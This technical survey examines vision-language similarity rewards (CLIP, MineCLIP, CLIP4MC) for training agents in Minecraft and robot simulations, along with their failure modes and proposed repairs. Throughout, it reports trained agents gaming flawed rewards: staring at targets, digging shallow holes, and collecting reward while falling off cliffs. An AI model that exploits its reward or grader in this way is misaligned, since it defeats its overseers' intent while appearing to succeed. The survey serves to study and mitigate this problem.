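If the reward is the raw probability P, an agent could learn to stare at an object without moving closer to it. The agent receives the reward at every step, so staring for a long time can earn more than finishing the task. Suppose P is 0.4 while the agent looks at a nether portal from a distance, and an attempt ends after 500 steps or as soon as the agent completes the task. Staring for all 500 steps earns 500 × 0.4 = 200. An agent that finishes at step 50 earns at most 50, because P cannot exceed 1.

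Discounting later rewards narrows the gap, but staring still earns more. With MineDojo's discount of 1 percent per step, staring earns 39.7 and finishing at step 50 earns at most 39.5. Subtracting 1/N doesn't solve the problem either. With four texts and no discount, staring earns 0.15 per step, or 75 in total, while finishing at step 50 earns at most 37.5.

The second formula, DELTA, rewards only the change in P from one step to the next:

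rₜ = Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁

When these rewards are added up over an attempt of T steps, everything cancels except the first and last values:

(P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁) + … + (P_T − P_T₋₁) = P_T − P₀

If P starts at 0.1, an agent that turns towards the portal and raises P to 0.4 earns 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, however long it then stares. An agent that walks up to the portal until P reaches 0.9 earns 0.8. DELTA therefore removes the benefit of waiting, but it doesn't help if the view with the highest P is itself a false positive, because the agent still earns the most by ending there.

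DELTA is also more sensitive to noise. If P rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over 50 steps, the average reward is 0.016 per step. If each value of P has a random error of about 0.05, the difference between two values has an error of about 0.07, more than four times the average reward.

### MineDojo's training results

Fan and colleagues compared the formulas on four tasks with farm animals, where code checks for success. These are the success rates in percent:

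| Task | DIRECT | Raw probability | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

DIRECT was best on all four animal tasks. Fan and colleagues think it suits animals and monsters because they constantly move around, so an agent presumably can't easily keep one in view by standing still. They used DELTA for the four creative tasks, such as finding a portal. They write that DELTA worked better on those, but their published comparison covers only the animal tasks.

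Surprisingly, subtracting 1/N raised the result on hunting cows from 0 to 83.5 percent, possibly because the raw probability rewards the agent even when nothing relevant is in view. With four texts, that reward would be about 0.25 per step, or 125 over 500 steps, and an agent that finishes early would give up most of it. DIRECT, which subtracts 1/N, gives no reward for an irrelevant view.

The main experiment compared DIRECT with other rewards, including hand-written ones based on the game state, on the animal tasks and four combat tasks.

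| Task | MineCLIP, attention | Hand-written reward | Reward for success only | Off-the-shelf CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 48.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 52.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 41.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Combat a spider | 80.5 | 87.5 | 47.8 | 0.0 |
| Combat a zombie | 47.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Combat a zombie pigman | 1.6 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
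| Combat an enderman | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

MineCLIP's agents succeeded 37 percent of the time on average, compared with 45 percent for agents trained with hand-written rewards and 7 percent for those trained with the success reward alone. Fan and colleagues call the first two results comparable because a statistical test found no significant difference (p = 0.40), but with only eight tasks, the test could easily miss a real one. The rise from 7 to 37 percent is still good evidence that a similarity reward can help an agent learn simple tasks with visible outcomes.

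Agents trained with rewards from off-the-shelf CLIP failed at all eight tasks, even though agents trained with only the success reward beat the spider almost half the time. Fan and colleagues suspect that Minecraft's creatures look so unlike real ones that CLIP's reward misled the agents and was worse than no guidance.

MineCLIP's agents had two aids that limited the damage from false positives. First, on these eight tasks, they also received a reward when the game's code confirmed a success. Second, the program stored good attempts, including every successful one, and regularly trained the agent to copy them (self-imitation). An agent that succeeded once by luck could therefore learn from that success many times.

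Self-imitation can also reinforce mistakes. The program stored an unsuccessful attempt if its total reward was far enough above the average for the attempts already stored. On the creative tasks, where MineCLIP was the only source of reward, the required margin was just half a standard deviation. An agent that earned a high total by looking at the wrong thing could therefore learn to repeat that behavior.

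### The same reward without the extra help

MineCLIP's reward did much worse in later experiments that left out self-imitation and the penalty for jerky movements. In *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Lu (2024) used it to train agents to hunt cows, sheep, pigs and chickens, and still rewarded success. The agents succeeded 3.8 percent of the time with cows and between 0 and 5.3 percent of the time with the other animals.

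Jiang and Lu's own reward raised the rate on cows to 71.3 percent. They modified MineCLIP to estimate whether each small patch of the screen shows the object named in the instruction. Their "focal" reward is higher when the object covers more of the screen and is closer to the centre. An object at half the distance covers about four times the area, so the reward rises as the agent approaches it.

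They report that agents trained with MineCLIP's reward tended to stare at the target from a distance, so the animals' movement doesn't prevent staring. They explain this by saying the reward is "uncorrelated" with the distance to the target, but they measured a rank correlation between −0.37 and −0.59, which is weaker than the −0.70 to −0.84 they found for the focal reward. Since they counted animals out of view as infinitely far away, part of MineCLIP's correlation may only reflect whether the animal was visible. That part gives an agent no reason to go closer once the animal is in view.

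Killing the cow would probably have earned more than staring at it in this experiment. A kill earned 100 points, and attempts lasted at most 200 steps. If staring earned 0.5 points per step, it would bring in about 43 points after discounting, compared with about 80 for killing the cow at step 50. But a cow runs away after the first hit, so an agent rarely kills one by accident and can settle for a false positive, such as staring, because it hasn't discovered anything better.

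Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, also left out self-imitation when they tested similarity rewards on four of MineDojo's tasks. These are the success rates in percent:

| Task | MineCLIP | Off-the-shelf CLIP | Reward for success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat a spider | 11 | 59 | 84 |
| Milk a cow | 31 | 37 | 37 |
| Shear a sheep | 20 | 40 | 47 |
| Hunt a cow | 9 | 2 | 15 |

Neither similarity reward beat the success reward on any task. Off-the-shelf CLIP did better than MineCLIP on three of the four tasks, although it had failed completely in MineDojo's experiment. The setup was probably easier than MineDojo's, since agents trained on the success reward alone milked a cow 37 percent of the time, compared with never there. Each figure comes from only three training runs with five test attempts each. The agents with similarity rewards apparently received no reward for success,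 so the comparison doesn't show how an agent would do with both rewards.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify which of two pictures was closer to the goal. MineCLIP was right on 39 to 56 percent of the pairs, depending on the task, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It normally takes 16 frames as input, so single pictures may have put it at a disadvantage. But a reward gives an agent little guidance on what to do next if it isn't reliably higher for situations closer to success.

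### One block or a deep hole?

Jiang and Lu also trained agents on two of MineDojo's creative tasks, laying carpet and digging a hole. For each task, they trained one agent with MineCLIP's reward and one with the focal reward, and watched ten attempts by each. Both carpet agents kept laying carpets. The digging agent trained with MineCLIP's reward tended to dig out one block, stand beside the shallow hole and look at it, while the one trained with the focal reward stood in its hole and kept digging downwards.

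Jiang and Lu consider both behaviours reasonable, because both match the words "dig a hole". The first agent's behaviour is therefore not a clear false positive. The instruction doesn't give a depth, and the right depth depends on what the hole is for. One block is enough to bury a chest, but a person who wants to start a mine needs the second agent.

Neither instruction specified how deep to dig, and each agent settled on a depth its reward favoured rather than working out what the person wanted. The first agent had probably learned that a view of a shallow hole already scored well, so it gained little from digging further. The second received more reward when the hole filled the centre of the screen, which presumably happens when an agent stands inside a hole and looks down.

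This also makes MineDojo's results on digging harder to interpret. Its agents succeeded about 90 percent of the time, but MineDojo used MineCLIP to judge success, and many of those successes may have been one-block holes. "Build a sandstone palace" leaves far more unspecified than "dig a hole". An agent trained on the similarity score could likewise build only as much of the rooms, towers and doors as it needs for a high-scoring view.

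### Rewards for falling off cliffs

In the most detailed study of false positives in training, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), Huang, Liu and colleagues trained agents in three simpler games: Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft; Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about collecting keys and treasure; and a MiniGrid task that requires touching several objects in the right order.

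Each agent worked through a list of instructions written by experts, such as "climb down the middle ladder". It received the game's own rare rewards, plus the cosine similarity between its play and the current instruction. One version compared the instruction with the latest frame, and the other with a series of recent frames. Once the agent had earned a total of 2 from an instruction, the program moved on to the next. An agent with a similarity of 0.4 at every step would move on after five steps, even if it didn't follow the instruction.

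Huang and colleagues retrained CLIP on expert play from each game. They included altered examples, such as footage in the wrong order, so that CLIP would learn to give them low scores. The retrained model still gave high scores to backwards footage, instructions with "do not" added, and attempts with steps missing or in the wrong order.

The similarity rewards made the agents worse. In MiniGrid, agents without any extra reward scored 24.9 on a measure that combines the success rates for the individual instructions. Agents that received an exploration reward, which depends only on how new a view is to the agent, scored 55.5. Agents with similarity rewards scored 12.4 or 19.4, depending on the version of the reward. Both versions also did worse than the exploration reward alone in the other two games. In Crafter, this was partly because the fixed list of instructions didn't cover what to do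 when a zombie attacks.

The retrained CLIP models had looked reliable in tests, but in Montezuma's Revenge they rewarded agents across large parts of the map and even for falling off cliffs. In Crafter, 98 percent of the examples they rewarded in tests were correct, yet agents trained on these rewards still did poorly. Huang and colleagues attribute this to situations unlike those in the training footage, which arise because a learning agent spends much of its time doing things an expert never would.

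### Why false positives hurt more than missed successes

When a reward model misses a success, the agent loses some guidance but can still reach the goal by exploring. A false positive rewards the agent for going to the wrong place, which encourages it to return. Huang and colleagues tested this in Montezuma's Revenge with simulated reward models that used the agent's exact position instead of CLIP, so they could add one kind of mistake at a time.

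| Extra reward | Agents that reached the exit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Correct rewards for instructions | 100% |
| Exploration | 100% |
| Exploration and correct rewards for instructions | 100% |
| Exploration and small rewards for getting near each target | 73.3% |
| Exploration and rewards for instructions in any order | 16.7% |

Agents trained with only an exploration reward always reached the exit. Training them this way is like using a reward model that misses every success. They learned faster than agents that received only correct rewards for following instructions, because they found a shortcut that the experts' instructions had left out. Adding false positives to the exploration reward lowered the success rate.

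The rewards for getting near a target were small, but an agent could collect them while falling off a nearby cliff. In the last row, which had the worst result, the final instruction was to walk left to the door, so agents kept heading there without the key to open it. They would have earned more by completing all the instructions, but even the exploration reward didn't stop most of them from doing this.

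A second experiment supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues removed the rewards from a given percentage of the correct places, or added false rewards of 0.1 to the same percentage of the map. The false rewards did more damage, but equal percentages don't mean equal numbers of mistakes. For example, if a map has 1,000 places and 20 are correct, 10 percent means 100 false rewards but only two missing ones.

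Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, in which a situation n steps from the goal is worth γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.95, a situation 40 steps away is worth 0.13. If a false positive makes the goal seem only 10 steps away, the estimate rises to 0.60, and the agent is drawn to a situation worth much less than that. There it may find more false positives. They show that a known limit on how far an agent can fall short of the best behaviour holds up when estimates are too low, but can become much looser when they are too high. A looser limit doesn't prove that an agent will do worse, so the simulated rewards are stronger evidence.

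Replacing cosine similarity with another kind of judge doesn't necessarily prevent this. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent trained on a nut-assembly task with rewards from a vision-language model. Its rewards rose during training because it exploited false positives, but it never completed the task.

### A more cautious reward

Huang and colleagues propose a reward called BiMI, short for binary mutual information, that accepts more missed successes in exchange for fewer false positives:

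r = max(b − f, 0)

Here b is 1 if the similarity is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold is chosen to let through at least 90 percent of known matches. The agent earns the reward only once per instruction, so staring for 500 steps earns no more than a single glance.

The other term, f, is the share of steps at which the same instruction passed the threshold in the previous round of training. If "climb down the middle ladder" passed at 60 percent of steps, the model is probably responding to something other than climbing, and the reward falls to 0.4. If it passed at 2 percent, the reward is 0.98.

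These are the scores for the version that uses only the latest frame:

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Exploration | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| BiMI and exploration | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI scored three times as high as plain similarity in MiniGrid, and it worked well combined with exploration in Montezuma's Revenge. But on its own it never beat exploration. Adding it to exploration made little difference in MiniGrid and lowered the score in Crafter from 19.7 to 11.0. Training was also fairly short, especially in Montezuma's Revenge, where agents played 8 million frames, compared with the roughly one billion needed to master the game.

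Huang and colleagues blame the subtraction of f for BiMI's poor result in Crafter, where an agent has to keep drinking water to survive. The subtraction treats such repetition as a sign of error, and the score rose from 8.0 to 10.7 without it. Building in Minecraft also requires repetition, since an agent may have to place hundreds of similar blocks.

BiMI also needs a list of instructions that each have a recognisable end. In their theoretical argument, Huang and colleagues assume that particular game states correspond to fulfilling each instruction, and they leave ambiguous instructions to future work. "Climb down the middle ladder" fits this assumption well, but for "build a sandstone palace", someone would first have to decide which smaller steps to reward and what counts as finishing each one.

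## How far do retraining, larger models and better formulas repair the score?

BiMI changes when an agent earns a reward, but not the similarity scores behind that reward. Other researchers have tried to improve the scores with more realistic pictures, larger models, better formulas or better training data. Some of these repairs work very well. A simulated robot learned to kneel and do the splits from CLIP's score alone, and an improved version of MineCLIP more than tripled Minecraft agents' average success rate at hunting. But the outcomes in these experiments are concrete and mostly easy to see, and none of the instructions is as open as "build a sandstone palace".

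### Subtracting the ordinary situation

The embedding of a screenshot records many details unrelated to the goal, such as the background colour. Rocamonde and colleagues propose a formula called goal-baseline regularisation to remove some of them. It needs a second text, the baseline, that describes the ordinary situation. If the goal is "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot". The difference between the two texts' embeddings should then represent mainly kneeling.

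Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the current picture, all scaled to length one, and let L be the straight line through b and g. The reward is

r = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

where proj(s) is the point on L closest to s, and α is a number from 0 to 1. With α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary cosine similarity. With α = 1, only the picture's position along the line counts.

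Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for posture and one for background. The goal text has the embedding g = (0.8, 0.6) and the baseline text has b = (−0.8, 0.6), so they differ only in posture. One picture shows the robot kneeling in front of an unusual background, and another shows it half crouching in front of an ordinary one.

| Picture | Embedding | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
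| Kneeling, unusual background | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.28 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Half crouching, ordinary background | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Plain cosine similarity gives the wrong picture a higher score because of its background. Full regularisation replaces the second number of both pictures with 0.6, the value the texts share, and the picture of the kneeling robot then scores higher.

The formula can also discard important information. If the second number recorded whether the robot was falling over, setting α = 1 would remove that information from the score. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore tune α, and found that most values between 0 and 1 worked better than either endpoint.

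### A car on a mountain and a robot in eight poses

Rocamonde and colleagues first tried CLIP's score on two standard exercises for learning agents. In one, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the score was highest when the pole was upright, and agents learned the task perfectly.

In the other exercise, a car has to reach a flag at the top of a mountain. With the standard version's very plain graphics, CLIP's score was highest at roughly the right place, but it changed so unevenly along the way that no agent learned the task. The researchers added realistic textures to the mountain and the car. With these and regularisation, the score rose along the slope much as the hill does, and agents succeeded every time for most values of α. The textures changed only the scene's appearance, so the original failure was probably due to unfamiliar pictures.

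The main experiment used a simulated humanoid robot and eight poses. The only reward was plain cosine similarity, and the text for each pose was the first one tried. The robot succeeded every time it tried to kneel, sit in the lotus position, stand up, raise its arms or do the splits. It succeeded in 64 percent of attempts at putting its hands on its hips, and never managed to stand on one leg or cross its arms.

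Realistic pictures helped here too. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the success rate for kneeling was 36 percent. More realistic colours raised it to 91 percent, and a better camera position raised it to 100 percent.

A person judged these attempts, not the model that supplied the reward, so the experiment is some of the best evidence that an agent can maximise a similarity score and end up doing what a person wanted. The standard was fairly lenient, though, because an attempt counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the 100 steps. The judge was also one of the researchers. They tested only the highest-scoring agent from four training runs per pose, so a 100 percent success rate doesn't mean every run worked.

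The robot has rounded feet, which may make it impossible to stand on one leg. The other two difficult poses look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't detect such small differences. Regularisation didn't help with any of the three poses. Setting α to 0.2 made little difference, and higher values made the results worse.

The size of the model made a large difference. The researchers repeated the kneeling experiment with four versions of CLIP, one from OpenAI and three from OpenCLIP, an open project that trains models of the same design. Robots trained with the largest succeeded every time, and robots trained with the other three never did. The researchers also measured how well each model's reward matched human labels of single pictures, using the distance

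D = √[(1 − ρ) / 2]

where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the reward and the labels. D is 0 for a perfect match and 0.71 for no correlation. It fell steadily as the models grew, while the success rate jumped from 0 to 100 percent between the two largest. Steady progress on labelled pictures therefore gave little warning of when an agent would start to succeed. The jump rests on one pose and two training runs per model.

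### Why a pose suits a similarity score

"A humanoid robot kneeling" reads like an image caption. Most kneeling robots look alike, and one frame from a good angle shows whether the knees are on the ground. The robot also has to hold the pose, so it is following the instruction when it keeps collecting reward by staying still, whereas a Minecraft agent that collects reward by staring at a cow isn't doing its task.

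Running lacks most of these advantages. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MVR* that a runner has to alternate its legs, but a reward based on single pictures encourages the robot to repeat whichever pose looks most like "running". They compared three groups of robots. The first received only a hand-written reward for the task, and the second also received CLIP's score. The third received the hand-written reward and a score from MVR, their own method, which applies a video version of CLIP to 64-frame clips filmed from four angles. The maximum is 1,000 points.

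| Task | Hand-written reward | With CLIP's score | With MVR's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 511 | 535 | 927 |
| Run | 648 | 15 | 749 |
| Climb stairs | 283 | 45 | 209 |
| Slide | 515 | 163 | 735 |
| Stand | 577 | 729 | 919 |
| Balance, simple | 257 | 654 | 300 |
| Balance, hard | 92 | 107 | 96 |
| Sit, simple | 822 | 294 | 861 |
| Sit, hard | 512 | 323 | 757 |

Adding CLIP's score hurt performance badly on running and also hurt it on two other movement tasks. It helped with standing and balancing, where the robot has to hold a pose. The averages are rough, since each comes from three training runs that often differed widely.

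CLIP's score also lowered the results for sitting, although sitting is a pose. To sit, a robot has to be in the right place relative to the chair, whereas all the poses in the kneeling experiment involved only the robot's own body. Luo and colleagues found that the robot's position relative to the chair is easier to judge from the side.

Video clips from several angles address two faults, missing motion and hidden parts. MVR's score did better than the hand-written reward alone on every task except the stairs. Using several cameras would also help with scoring a building, but only if some were inside it.

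### Household tasks and phone apps

In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) tested similarity rewards on a wider range of instructions. They trained agents in Playhouse, a simulated home where the agent has to find an object, lift it or put it near another object. They also used AndroidEnv, a simulated phone on which the agent has to open a given app. To compute the rewards, they used models with CLIP's design rather than OpenAI's release, and didn't retrain them for either environment.

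The reward starts with a softmax over the instruction and a list of competing texts, which describe other goals an agent can achieve in the same environment. If the instruction's probability exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the attempt ends. Otherwise it receives 0.

The softmax over the list of texts cancels out anything in the picture that raises its similarity to every text by the same amount, so some irrelevant features no longer affect the result. The agent also can't earn more by staring, because the first reward ends the attempt. But a false positive also earns the full reward and ends the attempt, and the result still depends on which texts are in the list, as in the sheep-shearing example.

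Baumli and colleagues trained the agents without any information about true success, which they recorded separately, from the simulator. As the agents earned more of the similarity reward, their true success on new goals rose too. A steady gap remained between the two because the similarity model made mistakes, but true success never fell while the similarity reward kept rising. The researchers claim this only for the amount of training they did.

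Here too, larger models recognised success more accurately, and agents trained with their rewards achieved more. The models ranged from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Unlike the kneeling result, this finding comes from a wide range of goals.

In the phone tasks, texts that described the finished state, such as "Screenshot of [app] on Android", produced better agents than commands like "Open [app]". Baumli and colleagues think this is because CLIP's training captions describe what is in a picture. Describing the finished state is hard when the instruction is abstract, because whoever rewrites "build a sandstone palace" as a detailed description has to decide what the palace should look like.

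Baumli and colleagues mention building a house as an abstract goal that is hard to check with code. But all their experiments used goals that the simulator could check, which let them measure the agreement.

### Have larger models removed the limits since?

Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger and more capable models to overcome most of CLIP's limitations. Work from 2025 and 2026 gives this only limited support.

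In *ARM-FM* (2025), agents trained with CLIP's score and goal-baseline regularisation made no progress on any of the MiniGrid tasks. The suggested causes are weak spatial reasoning and the game's abstract graphics. *VLP* (2025) compares rewards for robot arms. Training with its own reward model, which learned from comparisons between attempts, gave an average success rate of 71 percent, far above the rates for CLIP's score with α set to 0 or 1. The comparison leaves out intermediate values of α, which had mostly worked better in the kneeling experiment.

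Chen and colleagues' Minecraft agents did worse with similarity rewards than with a reward for success alone. The researchers also tested CLIP on six simpler control tasks. Agents trained on its score always succeeded at pole balancing, rope straightening and a soccer task. They succeeded 67 percent of the time at sweeping an object into a hole, 33 percent at opening a drawer and never at moving a glass of water. On the drawer task, CLIP gave the better of two pictures the higher score only 7 percent of the time.

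Other results are more favourable. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reran an earlier comparison on robot tasks and got better results from CLIP's score than the original paper had reported, so some published figures for CLIP may be too low. In *Reward-Zero* (2026), a small version of CLIP recognised 13 of 18 steps towards a goal, about as many as the best methods that first had a vision-language model describe the picture, which recognised 12. CLIP was also about 400 times faster, which matters when an agent needs a reward at every step.

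The negative results don't refute the prediction about size, because they came from models smaller than the only one that taught the robot to kneel. Chen and colleagues used a version of CLIP called ViT-L/14, and Luo and colleagues used ViT-H-14. Models of these two sizes had failed to teach kneeling too. Luo and colleagues also compared two sizes of their video model. The larger one did clearly better at running and somewhat better at one sitting task, but slightly worse on the slide task and about the same at standing.

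There is more reason to doubt that making the model larger will be enough for complicated scenes, because newer models of CLIP's type still often confuse which property belongs to which object. A scene with only a robot on an empty floor doesn't test for this confusion.

### Retraining MineCLIP to reward getting closer

MineCLIP was meant to fix CLIP's unfamiliarity with Minecraft images. However, Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) report in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* that its reward is about equally high whenever the object named in the instruction is in view. Their replacement, CLIP4MC, has the same architecture but is trained differently.

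First, they cleaned the data. They transcribed the YouTube videos again with a better speech recogniser, divided each clip into three segments, and kept the segment that MineCLIP matched best to the words. They then kept half of the 1.28 million clip-text pairs, favouring clips in which the named object looked large. Because MineCLIP helped select the clips, some of its mistakes may have carried over.

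Second, they taught the model to give lower scores when the object is far away. If the named object covers less than 2 percent of the picture, the training program sometimes swaps the clip with one that doesn't match the text. The probability of a swap is

P = 0.5 × max(0, 1 − size / 0.02)

where size is the share of the picture that the object covers. A cow that covers 1 percent leads to a swap 25 percent of the time, and one that covers 0.4 percent leads to a swap 40 percent of the time. The model therefore learns a weaker match for distant cows, and the reward rises as an agent approaches. Jiang and Lu's focal reward gives agents the same kind of guidance.

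The researchers trained agents on eight tasks that code can check, and every agent also received 100 points for a real success. These are the success rates in percent:

| Task | Original MineCLIP | MineCLIP with cleaned data | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 11.6 | 17.3 | 39.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5 | 33.0 | 45.9 |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5 | 14.1 | 30.6 |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0 | 15.3 | 26.1 |
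| Average of the other four tasks (calculated) | 74.4 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

Most of the improvement is in hunting, where the agent has to keep chasing a fleeing animal. The original MineCLIP already worked well on milking, shearing and the two combat tasks. The cleaned data seems to have fixed at least one false positive. Agents trained to hunt chickens with the original MineCLIP tended to look at the sky, apparently because that view scored well.

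The gains are probably somewhat overstated. Jiang and colleagues saved several versions of their two models during training and reported the ones whose agents did best, whereas MineCLIP had only one official version. The results also varied a lot between training runs. But CLIP4MC came first on all eight tasks, with a large lead in hunting.

Retraining CLIP for a new environment doesn't always help. Hamm (2026), in *Integrating Symbolic Planning and Continuous Control via Multi-Modal Goal Embeddings*, adapted CLIP's image encoder to scenes of a simulated robot arm and found no improvement in the robot's success. However, that system used CLIP's embeddings to specify the robot's goal, not to supply a reward.

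The CLIP4MC paper predicts no benefit on creative tasks. In "dig a hole", there is no hole to approach until the agent has dug one, so the size of the object can't be used to measure early progress. To check whether CLIP4MC could still teach this task, the paper trained one agent with CLIP4MC's reward and another with MineCLIP's, then used MineCLIP to grade 100 attempts by each. The agent trained with CLIP4MC scored well above random behaviour but below the one trained with MineCLIP.

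The second agent had an advantage, because MineCLIP was used both to train it and to score it. Jiang and colleagues speculate that their agent's true success rate is high too, but they base this on MineDojo's own figure for digging, which has the same problem. Nobody checked the holes, so either agent may have dug only one block.

### Learning from real successes

The distance to an object is only a rough measure of progress. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) corrects the score using successful attempts. Agents trained on similarity alone failed at all ten of the paper's robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or closing a window, with or without goal-baseline regularisation. In the door task, an agent with a similarity reward moved the robot's gripper to where it would be after opening the door, but never touched the handle.

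FuRL leaves the image and text encoders unchanged and adds a small network after each. These networks learn from pairs of pictures, using the loss

max(0, r(worse) − r(better) + δ)

where r is the similarity reward and δ is a safety margin. In some pairs, the better picture comes from a successful attempt and the worse one from a failure. In others, both come from the same successful attempt and the later picture is the better one. If the worse picture scores 0.30, the better one scores 0.28 and the margin is 0.10, the loss is 0.12, and training changes the networks until the better picture leads by at least 0.10.

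The networks need successes to learn from, so a second agent, trained only on the success reward, takes turns controlling the robot and helps find the first ones.

Agents with only the success reward had an average success rate of 37 percent. Adding CLIP's score barely changed this (38 percent), but adding it with FuRL's corrections raised the rate to 70 percent. With LIV, a similar model designed for robots, FuRL raised the rate from 28 to 76 percent. Part of this gain came from better exploration, since taking turns with the second agent raised LIV's rate to 54 percent before any correction to the score.

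*Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025) also supports learning from rankings. With the same data and architecture, simple ranking objectives gave more accurate and robust rewards than more elaborate ones.

A much simpler repair changes only when the agent earns the reward. Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, trained Minecraft agents to collect items such as logs and sand. Their agents earned a MineCLIP reward only when the score reached a new maximum for the current attempt, plus 1 for getting the item. The MineCLIP reward was

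0.005 × max(0, average score − 21)

with the average taken over the last 50 steps. An agent whose average rises from 22 to 23 to 24 earns 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015. If it then stares at the same view, it earns nothing more.

Like MineDojo's DELTA formula, the rule stops rewarding an agent for staring but still rewards it for reaching a false positive. Unlike DELTA, it doesn't penalize the agent when the score falls. It also gives more reward for raising the score slowly. An agent that goes from 22 to 24 in steps of 0.5 sets five new records instead of three and earns 0.050 instead of 0.030. Nottingham and colleagues didn't test the rule separately, so its contribution to their agents' success is unknown.

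### What would the repairs need for a palace?

The table lists the fault that each repair treats and the tested task that comes closest to an abstract instruction.

| Repair | Fault | Closest task tested |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic textures | Unfamiliar pictures | Kneeling |
| Goal-baseline regularisation | Irrelevant features | Crossing the arms |
| Larger models | Inaccurate matching | Putting one object near another |
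| Competing goals and a threshold | Irrelevant features, staring | Putting one object near another |
| Video from several angles | Missing motion, hidden parts | Sitting on a chair |
| CLIP4MC | Mismatched training data, no signal of progress | Digging a hole |
| FuRL | No signal of progress | Opening a door |
| Reward only for a new maximum | Staring | Collecting an item |

Digging a hole is the most open-ended of these, and it is also the only one without an independent check of success.

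Several of the repairs require information that an abstract instruction doesn't provide. CLIP4MC's swapping requires an object that exists before the agent starts. FuRL requires a program that recognises success, but a program that could recognise a successful palace would make the similarity score unnecessary. People could label successful palaces instead, but the networks would learn what those palaces have in common and might give low scores to an original one. Baumli and colleagues' method requires a list of competing goals, which is hard to choose for a palace.

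Realistic pictures and larger models don't have these requirements, so they are the easiest repairs to try on a palace. They could make CLIP better at recognising sandstone and towers. But Rocamonde and colleagues warn that even with better models, a reward will be wrong if the text doesn't contain enough information about what the person wants. They expect this risk to be greater for tasks that are hard to describe in a single prompt, and suggest using a model that can discuss the task with the user. Such a model could ask whether the palace should have rooms.

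## What do evaluators use instead, and does it judge abstract instructions better?

Most recent evaluators of open-ended building tasks use a vision-language model (VLM) as the judge. These judges usually agree with people more often than CLIP similarity does, but in published results they still disagree with people in 17 to 38 percent of cases on open-ended building requests. Code that inspects the game state can check what the agent built far more exactly, but it only covers requirements that someone has written down. People can judge almost any instruction, but they are expensive, and they miss what their footage doesn't show.

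### GPT-4V as an architecture critic

Zhang and colleagues rejected CLIP similarity for judging their building agents and instead used GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that accepts images. They composed each of their 20 instructions by randomly picking a building type and several features. One was for a cute mansion with red walls and large glass windows, and another was for a big house of colourful wool.

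Four agents attempted every instruction. The first used GPT-4 to write code for the building directly from the instruction. The second also used GPT-4, but had it answer five questions about things like the building's size and materials before writing the code. The third generated a picture of the building and passed it to GPT-4V, which wrote the code. The fourth turned a generated picture into a 3D plan and placed the blocks with a controller trained on examples.

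The judge had four criteria:

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the building consistent with the instruction? |
| Complexity | Is it large and complex? |
| Quality | Does it look good? |
| Functionality | Does it have the necessary functions and structures, such as windows and entrances? |

Only correctness and functionality are directly relevant to whether the agent fulfilled the instruction. A small, plain house may be exactly what someone asked for and still lose points on complexity.

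Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4V to judge buildings in two ways. In the first, they gave it the instruction and screenshots of two buildings, asked which was better overall, and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. In the second, GPT-4V scored one building at a time on each criterion, and the sum was the overall score.

Forty-nine people judged the buildings in the same two ways. The majority vote decided each paired comparison. The researchers put everyone's direct scores on a common scale and averaged them.

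Four agents form six pairs, so 20 instructions give 120 comparisons. GPT-4V chose the same building as the human majority in 62.5 percent of them. With the direct scores, GPT-4V and people ranked two agents' buildings in the same order 67 percent of the time on the overall score and 68 percent on correctness. On the other three criteria, agreement ranged from 52 to 71 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

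If the 120 comparisons were independent, the margin of error on 62.5 percent would be about nine points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because every building appears in three comparisons. GPT-4V did better than guessing overall, but its 52 percent on one criterion is indistinguishable from guessing. People don't always agree about buildings, so 100 percent isn't a realistic target. But in *Code4Scene*, annotators preferred the same scene 81 percent of the time, which suggests GPT-4V had room to improve.

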